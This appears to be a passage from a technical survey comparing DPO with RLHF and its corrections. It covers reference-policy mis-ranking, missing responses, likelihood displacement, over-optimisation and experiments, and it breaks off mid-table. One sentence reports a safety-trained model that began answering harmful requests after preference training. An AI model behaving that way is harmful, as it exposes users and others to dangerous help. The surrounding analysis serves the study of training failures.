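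## Reference policies that rank the preferred response lower

DPO, IPO and RLHF all compare the trained policy with a reference policy, which may give the worse of two responses the higher probability. DRPO needs the reference policy to describe how the responses were sampled, but Yang and colleagues focus on how it ranks them. They argue that DPO and RLHF are no longer equivalent when the reference policy ranks the responses wrongly, even if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

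### The condition on the optimal policy

Let $\delta_\pi$ be the pair log-ratio of a policy $\pi$, with $y_w$ as the response that most labellers prefer. The closed-form solution for RLHF gives

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair in the data, meaning that the optimal policy itself favours the response people prefer. They repeat the claim in this form on their conference poster.

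Suppose that $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$, the reward difference is 1 and $\beta = 0.5$. The reference policy makes $y_l$ about 20 times as likely as $y_w$. The optimal log-ratio is $-3 + 1/0.5 = -1$, so the pair violates the condition, and the optimal policy still makes $y_l$ 2.7 times as likely as $y_w$ although 73% of labellers prefer $y_w$.

DPO still finds this optimum. With unlimited labels, its loss on the pair is lowest when $\sigma\big(0.5\,(\delta + 3)\big)$ equals 73%, which happens at $\delta = -1$. The identity behind DPO holds whether the final log-ratio is positive or negative. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* had already proved in 2024 that perfect optimisation of either objective gives the same ratio of probabilities, however the reference policy ranks the responses. It also derived the same sign condition, but as a limit on how many pairs either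 method can rank correctly.

The error in Yang and colleagues' proof is in the step meant to show that DPO and RLHF disagree. They raise the log-ratio of the RLHF optimum slightly and find that the DPO loss falls, but they count only the comparisons that $y_w$ wins. Their argument relies only on $\sigma$ being increasing, so it would prove that the methods disagree on every pair, including those that satisfy the condition. Once the loss includes the 27% of comparisons that $y_l$ wins, moving the log-ratio away from $-1$ in either direction raises the loss.

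### The reply in the appendix

Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the algebra holds for either sign, but reply that the condition concerns the objectives. The DPO loss always falls as $\delta$ rises, so it has its optimum at infinite $\delta$, while the RLHF optimum may be at a negative $\delta$.

That is true of a flexible model when each pair has a single label. But the overshoot then doesn't depend on the sign of the optimum. If the reference log-ratio were +3 instead of −3, the RLHF optimum would be 5, the pair would satisfy the condition, and DPO would still overshoot. It overshoots because it treats one vote as a certain preference, a problem IPO was designed to address. A policy that overshoots also ends up favouring $y_w$, whereas Yang and colleagues warn of a policy that continues to favour $y_l$.

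Yang and colleagues call the region between $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ and zero an "undesirable solution space", because a policy there has improved on the reference but still ranks the pair wrongly. In the example, the RLHF optimum of −1 lies in this region. They accept that RLHF also returns such policies, and describe them as the correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. But they argue that an RLHF developer can diagnose the problem and adjust $\beta$ or the reward model, while the DPO loss curve does not reveal it. A DPO developer can also adjust $\beta$, however, and any value below 1/3 makes the optimum in the example favour $y_w$. The developer can also detect the problem from the log-ratio, which is already computed for the DPO loss.

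The reference policy's ranking does not bias DPO's estimate of the RLHF optimum, so the dispute is about whether that optimum is the right target.

### When a negative log-ratio is harmless

A negative log-ratio looks bad if $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the only possible responses, because the optimal policy in the example then answers with $y_w$ only 27% of the time, up from 5% under the reference policy.

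Real prompts have many acceptable answers. Suppose a reference policy can phrase a good answer in 1,000 ways, each with probability 0.05%, and gives one bad answer with probability 1%. Every comparison of a good phrasing with the bad answer has a log-ratio of −3, yet the policy gives a good answer 50 times as often as the bad one. With the same reward difference and $\beta$ as before, the optimal policy raises that ratio to about 370, but every pair still violates the condition.

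Length can also cause the reference policy to rank the preferred response lower, because longer responses usually have lower probability and labellers often prefer them. A log-ratio of −50 may be due almost entirely to an extra paragraph in $y_w$.

Experiments in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* also suggest that correct ranking is an unreliable goal. As a 2.8-billion-parameter model moved away from its reference policy during DPO training, its ranking accuracy and win rate at first rose together, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

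### The weakening gradient

Yang and colleagues also argue that, whatever the location of the optimum, training on badly ranked pairs stalls before $\delta_\theta$ reaches zero, because the weight of a training step on a pair, $\sigma\big(-\beta(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$, becomes too small.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so the weight is one half for every pair, however negative $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is. It falls only as the policy moves. In the example it is 0.27 at the optimum of −1, and it would be 0.18 at zero. This decline makes DPO stop at the optimum, where the 73% of labels that favour $y_w$ have a weight of 0.27 and the 27% that favour $y_l$ have a weight of 0.73, so their effects cancel.

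The decline can still slow training when each pair has only one label. For the pair in the example, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.20 before the policy ranks it correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* derives the threshold for any pair, and reports that DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time validation loss was lowest.

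How much the weight falls depends on $\beta$. For a pair with $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -47$, the weight when the policy's log-probability margin reaches zero is 0.009 at $\beta = 0.1$ but 0.38 at $\beta = 0.01$. Developers use both values, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the gradient is far from vanishing.

### How many pairs violate the condition

Yang and colleagues checked the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts at $\beta = 0.1$ and found that 45.5% of pairs violate it. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward term $\Delta r^*/\beta$ averaged only 0.20. Because the reward term is so small, the 45.5% is essentially the share of pairs in which the reference policy gives $y_w$ the lower probability.

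The small reward term is doubtful because an average of 0.20 at $\beta = 0.1$ implies a reward difference of 0.02, at which labellers would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time. If the rewards came from a scoring model with a narrower scale than Bradley-Terry rewards, the calculation understates how far the optimum moves. If the typical reward difference were 2, which corresponds to 88% agreement, and the log-ratios were roughly normal, about 30% of pairs would violate the condition.

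The 2024 calculation, which used the proportion of raters who preferred each response, gave much lower figures. It treated unanimous votes as near-certain preferences, which probably overstates the reward term. For four models on the AlpacaFarm dataset, a perfectly trained policy would rank a median of 93% to 99% of pairs correctly over a range of $\beta$. The models' actual ranking accuracy was 40% to 42%, so most of their errors came from something other than the condition.

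To test the effect of a bad reference policy directly, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They used the resulting model as both the reference policy and the starting point for training on the remaining pairs, with either DPO or their own correction, constrained preference optimisation (CPO). The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each response with a fixed baseline.

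| Data used to corrupt the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

CPO recovers better from a bad start. But the table has no DPO run with an uncorrupted reference under the same judge, so it does not show how much the corruption hurt DPO. More corruption also left less data for training. A smaller $\beta$ would also let DPO move further from the bad reference, but Yang and colleagues did not try that here.

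### Constrained preference optimisation

CPO changes the target. It adds a bonus of $\gamma$ times the average $\delta_\pi$ over the preference pairs to the RLHF objective, which rewards the policy for giving $y_w$ a higher probability than $y_l$. The condition for the new optimum contains the reciprocals of the optimal policy's probabilities. Yang and colleagues replace these with the reference policy's probabilities, which gives the loss

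$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\text{ref}}) - m\big), \qquad m = \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

With the margin $m$, DPO needs a larger improvement to reach the same loss. Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough $\gamma$ makes $\delta$ positive for every pair, but the proof assumes that the margin shifts the optimum by exactly $m/\beta$. This is false when labellers disagree, because the loss subtracts the same margin whichever response is preferred. Under that assumption, a margin of 0.5 would bring $\delta$ to zero in the example, but the loss is lowest at $\delta = -0.44$. A margin of 1 would bring $\delta$ to 0.30.

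The formula for $m$ is also hard to apply to text. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so even a small $\gamma$ gives a very large margin. Every pair would then keep a weight of almost exactly 1 throughout training, and the reference policy would have no influence. Yet changing $\gamma$ from 0.10 to 0.25 raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.46% to 33.97%, which suggests that the code uses a smaller margin, perhaps the constant one that Yang and colleagues offer as a simplification.

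Their bound on the error from using the reference probabilities does not cover the experiments either, because at $\beta = 0.1$ it requires $\gamma$ below 0.01 and they used 0.25. They argue that CPO's guarantee of a positive log-ratio does not depend on this approximation.

### Replacing a negative log-ratio with zero

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, propose a simpler change, which they call Hybrid-DPO (HyPO). It ignores the reference policy on pairs where that policy favours the rejected response:

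$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\delta_\theta - \max\{0,\, \delta_{\text{ref}}\})\big).$$

On all other pairs, HyPO is identical to DPO. It is meant to counter the weakening of DPO's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call "premature satisfaction". At $\beta = 1$, with $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$ and $\delta_\theta = -1$, the pair's weight is 0.12 under DPO and 0.73 under HyPO.

The abbreviations CPO and HyPO are both ambiguous. CPO more often means contrastive preference optimisation, as it does in the DRPO comparison. HyPO can also mean hybrid preference optimisation, which combines a fixed preference dataset with fresh samples from the policy.

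HyPO changes only one term of the DPO loss, but the result no longer corresponds to a KL penalty from any fixed policy. Whether HyPO replaces the reference log-ratio depends on which response won, so the loss uses different references for the same pair when two labellers disagree. If labellers are evenly split on a pair with $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$, DPO leaves the policy's log-ratio at −3, but HyPO moves it to −1.5 even though the labels show no overall preference.

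The next table applies each method to the example, with unlimited labels, rewards of 1 and 0, and no other possible responses.

| Policy at β = 0.5 | Pair log-ratio | Probability of the preferred response | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −3.00 | 5% | 0.05 |
| RLHF and DPO | −1.00 | 27% | 0.13 |
| CPO, margin of 0.5 | −0.44 | 39% | 0.11 |
| HyPO | 1.40 | 80% | −0.18 |

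By the RLHF standard, HyPO is worse than no training. A developer who distrusts the reference policy may still prefer HyPO, because the policy it trains gives the better response 80% of the time. DPO would reach the same log-ratio at $\beta = 0.23$, but lowering $\beta$ loosens the penalty on every pair, while HyPO loosens it only on pairs where the reference policy ranks the preferred response lower.

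That selectivity helps when the label is right, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the error when the label is wrong and the reference policy correctly disagrees with it.

Yang and colleagues derive almost the same loss by another route. Their second method, E-CPOC, requires $\delta_\pi$ to exceed a threshold $c$ on every pair, and its loss replaces $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ with

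$$\frac{1}{\tau}\log\big(e^{\tau \delta_{\text{ref}}} + e^{\tau c}\big),$$

which approaches $\max\{c, \delta_{\text{ref}}\}$ as $\tau$ grows. Yuan and colleagues' smoothed version of HyPO simplifies to this expression. Yang and colleagues did not test E-CPOC, but they did test DPO with negative reference log-ratios set to zero, as a baseline for CPO. It achieved a win rate of 23.86% on AlpacaEval 2, against 33.97% for CPO. They did not report ordinary DPO in that comparison.

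### Results for the two corrections

In Yuan and colleagues' cleanest test, HyPO differed from DPO only in the one term. Both started from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model and used identical settings, with $\beta = 0.01$. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.3% with DPO and 28.8% with HyPO. The DPO policy ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly, and the HyPO policy 60.4%. DPO with an added supervised term for the preferred response had a win rate of 26.1%.

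At this $\beta$, premature satisfaction should be mild. For a pair with $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -47$, HyPO raises the initial weight from 0.50 to 0.62, and the weight when the policy's margin reaches zero from 0.38 to 0.50. The gain may therefore come partly from generally larger updates on these pairs. A control with a smaller $\beta$ or a higher learning rate could test this.

The headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, also reflects two other changes. The reference policy had already been trained with SimPO, which itself uses no reference policy, and the method used a constant margin of 10. On the same Llama model, these changes raised the win rate to 34.7%, so replacing the negative log-ratios accounts for less than half of the 10.4-point gain over DPO. A better reference policy does not remove the disagreements, since about 45% of pairs still had a negative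 log-ratio under the SimPO-trained policy.

In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, which used Llama 3 8B Instruct with an intact reference, CPO scored 26.57% on AlpacaEval 2, slightly ahead of SimPO at 25.91% and DPO at 25.09%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%, with 90% margins of error of about two points.

Yuan and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO and used the same GPT-4 judge on AlpacaEval 2, but their DPO model reached 40.9%. The two DPO baselines differ by 16 points, more than the gain either group reports for its correction on this model, so differences in training or evaluation settings can matter more than how the reference policy is treated.

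## Responses missing from the data

Because the DPO loss depends only on pair log-ratios, it does not control how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the dataset.

Suppose a prompt has three responses, with reference probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and $\beta = 1$. Labellers compare only the first two, and prefer response 1 with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time. Two very different policies fit these data equally well:

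| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.658 | 0.242 | 0.100 | 0.582 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | 0.582 | 1.77 |

Both policies make response 1 about 2.7 times as likely as response 2, which is all the loss requires. Response 3 can have any probability between 0 and 1, as long as the other two share the rest in the same ratio. If the true rewards of responses 1 and 2 are 1 and 0, policy A is optimal when response 3 has a reward of 0.62, and policy B is optimal when it has a reward of 5.01. The data contain no information about the reward of response 3.

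The training procedure determines which of these policies results. If the model stores a separate adjustable score for each response, gradient descent raises the score of response 1, lowers that of response 2 by the same amount and leaves that of response 3 unchanged. The resulting policy is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), close to policy A. A language model shares parameters between responses, so training on the first two can also raise or lower the score of the third.

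If both responses in each pair had come from the reference policy, 18% of the pairs would have compared response 3 with one of the others, and DPO could have estimated response 3's reward. The example therefore represents either a reused dataset whose responses came from other models, or a response too rare to appear in a sample, as almost all possible texts are.

### Coverage everywhere and coverage near the reference

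In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue that missing responses are a bigger problem for DPO than for RLHF. They measure coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, assuming the data come from the reference policy. *Global coverage* means this ratio stays below a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ for every policy. *Local coverage* requires a bound $C_{\text{loc}}$ only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

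Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. Leaving out constants, the shortfall from the preference-optimal policy's objective value is at most

$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF: } C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

RLHF needs only local coverage because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the policy assigns more probability to response 3, it generates response 3 more often, and the penalty increases. Offline DPO never samples from the policy, so its loss does not change.

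The result for RLHF also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded. In the example, a reward model restricted to scores between 0 and 1 must give response 1 a score of 1 and response 2 a score of 0. Its score for response 3 can be anything in that range, but RLHF still gives that response a probability between 5.6% and 14.0%. Without the bound, the reward model could score response 3 at 5.01, and RLHF would return policy B.

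DPO would have the same protection if its implicit rewards could differ by at most 1 across all three responses. Much of the protection that the comparison attributes to online sampling therefore comes from the bound. Developers can easily clip a reward model's output, but bounding a language model's log-ratios on every possible text is impractical.

Song and colleagues show that DPO needs global coverage using an example with three responses, the third of which the reference policy never produces. The implicit rewards of the first two are too low by the same small amount, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Their probabilities then sum to $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and the third response receives the remainder. When $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.1$, the third response receives 10% of the probability at $\beta = 1$ and 63% at $\beta = 0.1$. Because its probability under the reference policy is zero, the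 learned policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite and its objective value is minus infinity.

Gopalan and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether DPO can output such a policy. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so an equal error in both cancels. But a model with a separate score for each response would not reach such a policy by gradient descent, and a language model's reference policy gives no text a probability of exactly zero. The construction proves that a low DPO loss guarantees nothing about missing responses, but it does not show how often training goes wrong.

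Gopalan and colleagues add that full coverage is not sufficient either, because the one-parameter example fails even with a uniform reference policy. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' bound, which is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is small. With the skewed counts at $\beta = 1$, DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of about 1.0 even after the best constant shift, and more labels do not reduce it. Coverage keeps small errors on the data from growing elsewhere, but it does not enable the policy class to express the true reward.

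For text, both constants are very large. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the result for RLHF allows a KL divergence of up to 20. A policy within that limit could always give a response that the reference policy gives twice in a billion attempts, so $C_{\text{loc}}$ could be around 500 million. The two bounds explain why the methods differ, but neither is small enough to give a useful guarantee for a real training run.

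### Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples

The correction that Song and colleagues propose, hybrid preference optimisation, keeps the offline DPO loss and adds the missing penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

During training, the policy generates responses to the prompts, and the method uses these responses to estimate the KL divergence. They need no labels or reward model, but generating them takes computation that DPO avoids.

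In the worked example, a very small $\lambda$ selects the policy with the lowest KL divergence among those with the minimum DPO loss. That policy is (0.650, 0.239, 0.110), which would be optimal if response 3 had a reward of 0.73, the policy's average reward on the other two. The penalty therefore gives an unseen response a roughly average implicit reward. This limits the error but does not recover the true reward. The optimal probability of response 3 would be 0.3% if its true reward were −3, and about 90% if it were 5. A larger $\lambda$ would also pull the first two responses back towards equality, weakening a preference that the labels support.

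On TL;DR summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and three random seeds, the hybrid won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while DPO won 44.4%. The hybrid also had a lower KL divergence, at 49 compared with 69 for DPO. PPO still did better than the hybrid, and Song and colleagues suggest this may be because a learned reward model generalises better. For general chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% with the hybrid and 28.4% with DPO.

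A higher $\beta$ might achieve part of what an online penalty does, without any sampling. In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model at several values of $\beta$ and used 32 fresh responses per test prompt to estimate its KL divergence from the reference. The divergence fell as $\beta$ rose, even though the loss contains no penalty outside the data. They suggest that the DPO loss creates little pressure to move probability to responses very unlike those in the pairs. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show whether the online penalty improves the policy or only keeps it closer to the reference.

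### When the preferred response loses probability

Likelihood displacement occurs when the preferred response becomes less likely as the loss falls. It is one sign that probability has moved to responses outside the preference pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on both training and test data. Razin and colleagues call it *benign* if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse, as when their safety-trained model began to answer harmful requests.

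They reproduced the drop in the preferred response's probability by training on one prompt at a time, with a single pair of one-token responses. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, while the probability of "Yes" rose. Across all their models and token pairs, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21. The drop therefore doesn't require long responses or conflicting training examples.

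Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the vectors the model uses to represent tokens. Training moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. The components the two vectors share cancel, and any token whose vector points in the remaining direction becomes more probable.

In a one-dimensional example, "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, with starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" pushes the state in the positive direction, which favours "Yes" most. Once the log-odds of "No" over "Never" have risen by 2, the probabilities are 0.004 for "Never", 0.24 for "No" and 0.76 for "Yes".

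For longer responses, they add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of each response. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are these sums for the preferred and the rejected response, their similarity score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

The score is high when the rejected response's vector points the same way as the preferred one's and is longer. In UltraFeedback, it identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

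The same geometry can also shift probability towards better responses that are missing from the data. Song and colleagues describe three responses evenly spaced along a line, with only the first two in the data. The rewards printed in their example make the unseen response the worst, so the example works as intended only if the two reward weights are swapped, which makes the rewards 1, 5.5 and 10. Starting from a uniform policy at $\beta = 1$, DPO then lowers the probability of the preferred response from 33% to 1% and raises that of the unseen one to 99%, which is exactly the preference-optimal policy. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, where the pairs were drawn from only 50 of the responses, DPO and online reinforcement learning both lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best unseen one.

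A falling probability can therefore be correct. In the worked example, the preference-optimal policy makes response 1 less likely than before whenever response 3 has a reward above 2.35. A change in probability is an error when the model extrapolates incorrectly from the pairs it has. In the "Yes" and "No" case, a few comparisons between those two tokens would expose the mistake, so missing data is part of the problem. Shared parameters also contribute, since a model that could adjust "Yes" separately would not have raised its probability.

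RLHF does not automatically prevent this problem. A reward model that extrapolates along the same line would give "Yes" a high score, and the KL penalty would only limit how far the policy moved towards that response. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with IPO, so a finite target for each pair does not prevent it either.

Asadi and colleagues offer another explanation. They show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the data. The optimal policy for that objective gives a response in the data at most 37% of its reference probability if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. In the worked example with a reward of 1 for response 3, this policy's probabilities are (0.166, 0.061, 0.774), compared with (0.629, 0.231, 0.140) for the RLHF optimum.

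However, these two policies have the same DPO loss. The derivation proves that the loss is compatible with an objective that rewards displacement, but the loss is equally compatible with the RLHF objective, which does not reward it. The derivation cannot explain why training ends at one policy and not the other, whereas the account based on token vectors can.

### Penalising responses the data say little about

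Displacement concerns the probabilities of particular responses. *Over-optimisation* is a decline in the quality of the model's output while its training objective is still improving, typically because the policy has moved to responses whose rewards it estimates badly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent it. They prefer to measure a policy's distance from the data by

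$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which indicates how much an error in the learned reward can grow when the policy moves away from the reference. It is 1.2 for policy A and 8.1 for policy B. A policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response has a KL divergence of only 13.8, but a $C^\pi$ of a million.

Their method, χPO, penalises both the KL divergence and this quantity, which is the chi-squared divergence up to a shift and a scale. The derivation of DPO carries over, and the only change in the loss is that $\rho + \log\rho$ replaces $\log\rho$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of trained to reference probability. The effect is large for responses that gain a lot of probability. If the estimated rewards in the example are 1, 0 and 5.01, the KL penalty alone leads to policy B, which puts 90% on response 3. The combined penalty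 at the same $\beta$ leads to (0.413, 0.229, 0.357).

This *pessimism* lets Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The guarantee for DPO, by contrast, depends on the worst-covered policy in the class. The χPO bound contains the factor $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the highest possible reward. This factor is about 22,000 at $R = 5$, and Huang and colleagues regard a factor of this kind as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

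The policy (0.071, 0.029, 0.900) minimises the new loss, so the loss alone does not solve the problem in the worked example. The theorem excludes such policies by assuming that implicit rewards are bounded for all responses, including those outside the data. A limit of 6 on differences in implicit reward would exclude this policy, whose largest difference under χPO is 13.9. The same limit would allow policy B under DPO, where the largest difference is 5.0. The theorem also assumes that the pairs come from the reference policy. It further assumes that the policy class contains the optimum, so χPO does not answer the objection about small policy classes.

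Datasets written by other models violate the assumption about sampling, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposes a method that does not need that assumption. Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO) splits the pairs into separate subsets and trains a small adapter on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any adapter assigns and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two adapters give three responses probabilities of (0.30, 0.10, 0.60) and (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the combined policy is (0.67, 0.22, 0.11), ignoring a correction for each adapter's overall level. Response 3 ends up with a probability of only 0.11, although one adapter gave it 0.60.

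Pessimism of this kind works only where the adapters disagree. They all start from the same model, and if they all extrapolate from "Never" past "No" to "Yes", taking the minimum changes little. The guarantee covers only tabular policies, and its error bound grows with the number of possible responses. For the $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, the prescribed ensemble would need about 8,000 members, but the best-performing experiments used two or three.

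### Changing the pairs or fixing their probability

Another approach is to train on responses closer to those the final policy will give. RSO, one of the DPO variants that lost to DRPO on TL;DR, does this by rejection sampling. It draws responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and keeps each with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$. If the reward model is right, the accepted responses follow the preference-optimal policy exactly. But at $\beta = 0.1$, a response scoring 1 below the maximum is kept only once in 22,000 draws. The reward model is also trained on the original pairs, so if it is wrong about response 3, RSO collects many more examples of response 3 and labels them with the same error. On TL;DR, DRPO beat RSO more often than it beat the simpler variants cDPO and rDPO, so RSO's sampling method gave it no obvious advantage there.

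Off-policy reweighting, which Ackermann and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the existing pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. This changes the weights in a misspecified model's projection. In the one-parameter example, exact reweighting would give DPO the same solution as online DPO, despite the skewed counts. Reweighting has the same drawbacks as DRPO's importance ratios, and it cannot help with a response that appears in no pair.

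C2-DPO acts directly on displacement. Asadi and colleagues add a term that discourages both responses in a pair from moving the same way:

$$\lambda\Big(\log\rho_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) + \log\rho_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\Big)^2.$$

The loss already uses both logarithms, so the term adds almost no computation. If the policy meets the constraint and reaches a finite target on every pair, the preferred response must gain probability and the rejected one must lose it. A version that fixes the sum of the two probabilities would select policy A in the worked example. No policy can satisfy the logarithmic version exactly in that example, because the two responses would need probabilities of 0.742 and 0.273, which add up to more than 1. This is unlikely to matter for long texts, because their probabilities are tiny.

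A more serious conflict arises when one response appears in several pairs. If response 2 loses to response 1 but beats response 3, the constraint requires response 2 to become both less likely and more likely. The constraint also blocks useful displacement, in which the policy shifts probability to a response better than either one in the pair.

The table lists the guarantees alongside the measured results. The percentages for χPO and PEPO are AlpacaEval 2 win rates for a Llama and a Mistral model, each against the same model before training.

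| Method | What the theory promises | Main assumptions | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid DPO | Needs coverage only near the reference | Accurate rewards on reference samples, limited KL | 50.5% on TL;DR, DPO 44.4% |
| χPO | Competes with any well-covered policy | Pairs from the reference, optimum in the class, bounded implicit rewards | 70.7% and 82.8% |
| PEPO | The same, with unknown sampling | Tabular policies, Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards | 76.1% and 87.2% |
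| C2-DPO | Preferred response rises, rejected one falls | Constraint and target met on every pair | Higher MT-Bench quality than DPO, models up to 13B |

The χPO and PEPO figures come from the PEPO experiments on UltraFeedback, where DPO with an added supervised term reached 69.7% and 72.4%. Huang and colleagues had proved that this supervised term does not give χPO's guarantee for general policy classes. Other models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, so χPO's assumptions did not hold. The test therefore favours PEPO, which was designed for that situation, though many developers face the same situation.

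In the same experiments, DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one. PEPO's win rate levelled off instead. Its main runs combined the adapters token by token, a faster approximation that the theorem does not cover. PEPO also produces a set of models that must run together, so developers cannot easily train the result further. Each adapter learned from only a half or a third of the pairs, which could itself slow over-optimisation. Comparing PEPO with a version that averages the adapters' probabilities instead of taking the minimum would show how much of the gain comes from pessimism.

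## Experiments comparing DPO with online RLHF

Unlike offline DPO, online RLHF trains a separate reward model, uses it to label fresh responses from the current policy, and uses a different loss with its own settings. Any of these differences could produce a better result, but only some are relevant to whether DPO converges to the wrong policy. The most informative experiments change one and hold the others fixed.

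### The same preferences, different algorithms

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one that proposed DRPO) compared PPO with DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. It also tested iterative DPO, which generates new responses after each round, labels them and trains again.

For dialogue, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. The starting model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO closed nearly two thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO, so most of PPO's lead seems to come from newly labelled responses rather than the PPO loss. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties.

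The preference rule in the safety experiment favoured the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. The starting model had been trained on general instructions, and its outputs differed from the responses in the preference data. Supervised training on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%. Poor coverage would explain this pattern, although the supervised step also trained the model directly on safe answers. Iterative DPO was still much less helpful than PPO, so fresh samples did not remove the whole difference between the methods.

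In the programming experiments, test cases supplied the reward, so PPO and iterative DPO received correct labels for the new programs they generated. A developer with only a fixed set of human comparisons would not have these labels. The table shows the share of introductory APPS problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
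| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0% |
| PPO with normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| PPO with larger batches as well | 42.3% |
| PPO with a slowly moving reference policy as well | 44.4% |

PPO scored 16 points lower than iterative DPO before three tuning changes and 10 points higher after them. The result of comparing the two algorithms therefore depends partly on how much effort went into tuning each. On dialogue, the same changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, so tuning does not explain its lead there.

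On CodeContest, a harder problem set, offline DPO solved no problems and wrote meaningless fragments, while the supervised model solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. The DPO pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, so the policy trained on few of its own programs. This lack of coverage could cause a decline, but a fall to zero may also mean that the training run failed.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, controlled more strictly for the human or AI labels. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with each algorithm on five datasets, and trained each PPO reward model on exactly the pairs that DPO used. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO, averaged over eleven benchmarks and the five datasets. The table gives the overall scores and PPO's lead in four of the six skill categories.

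| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
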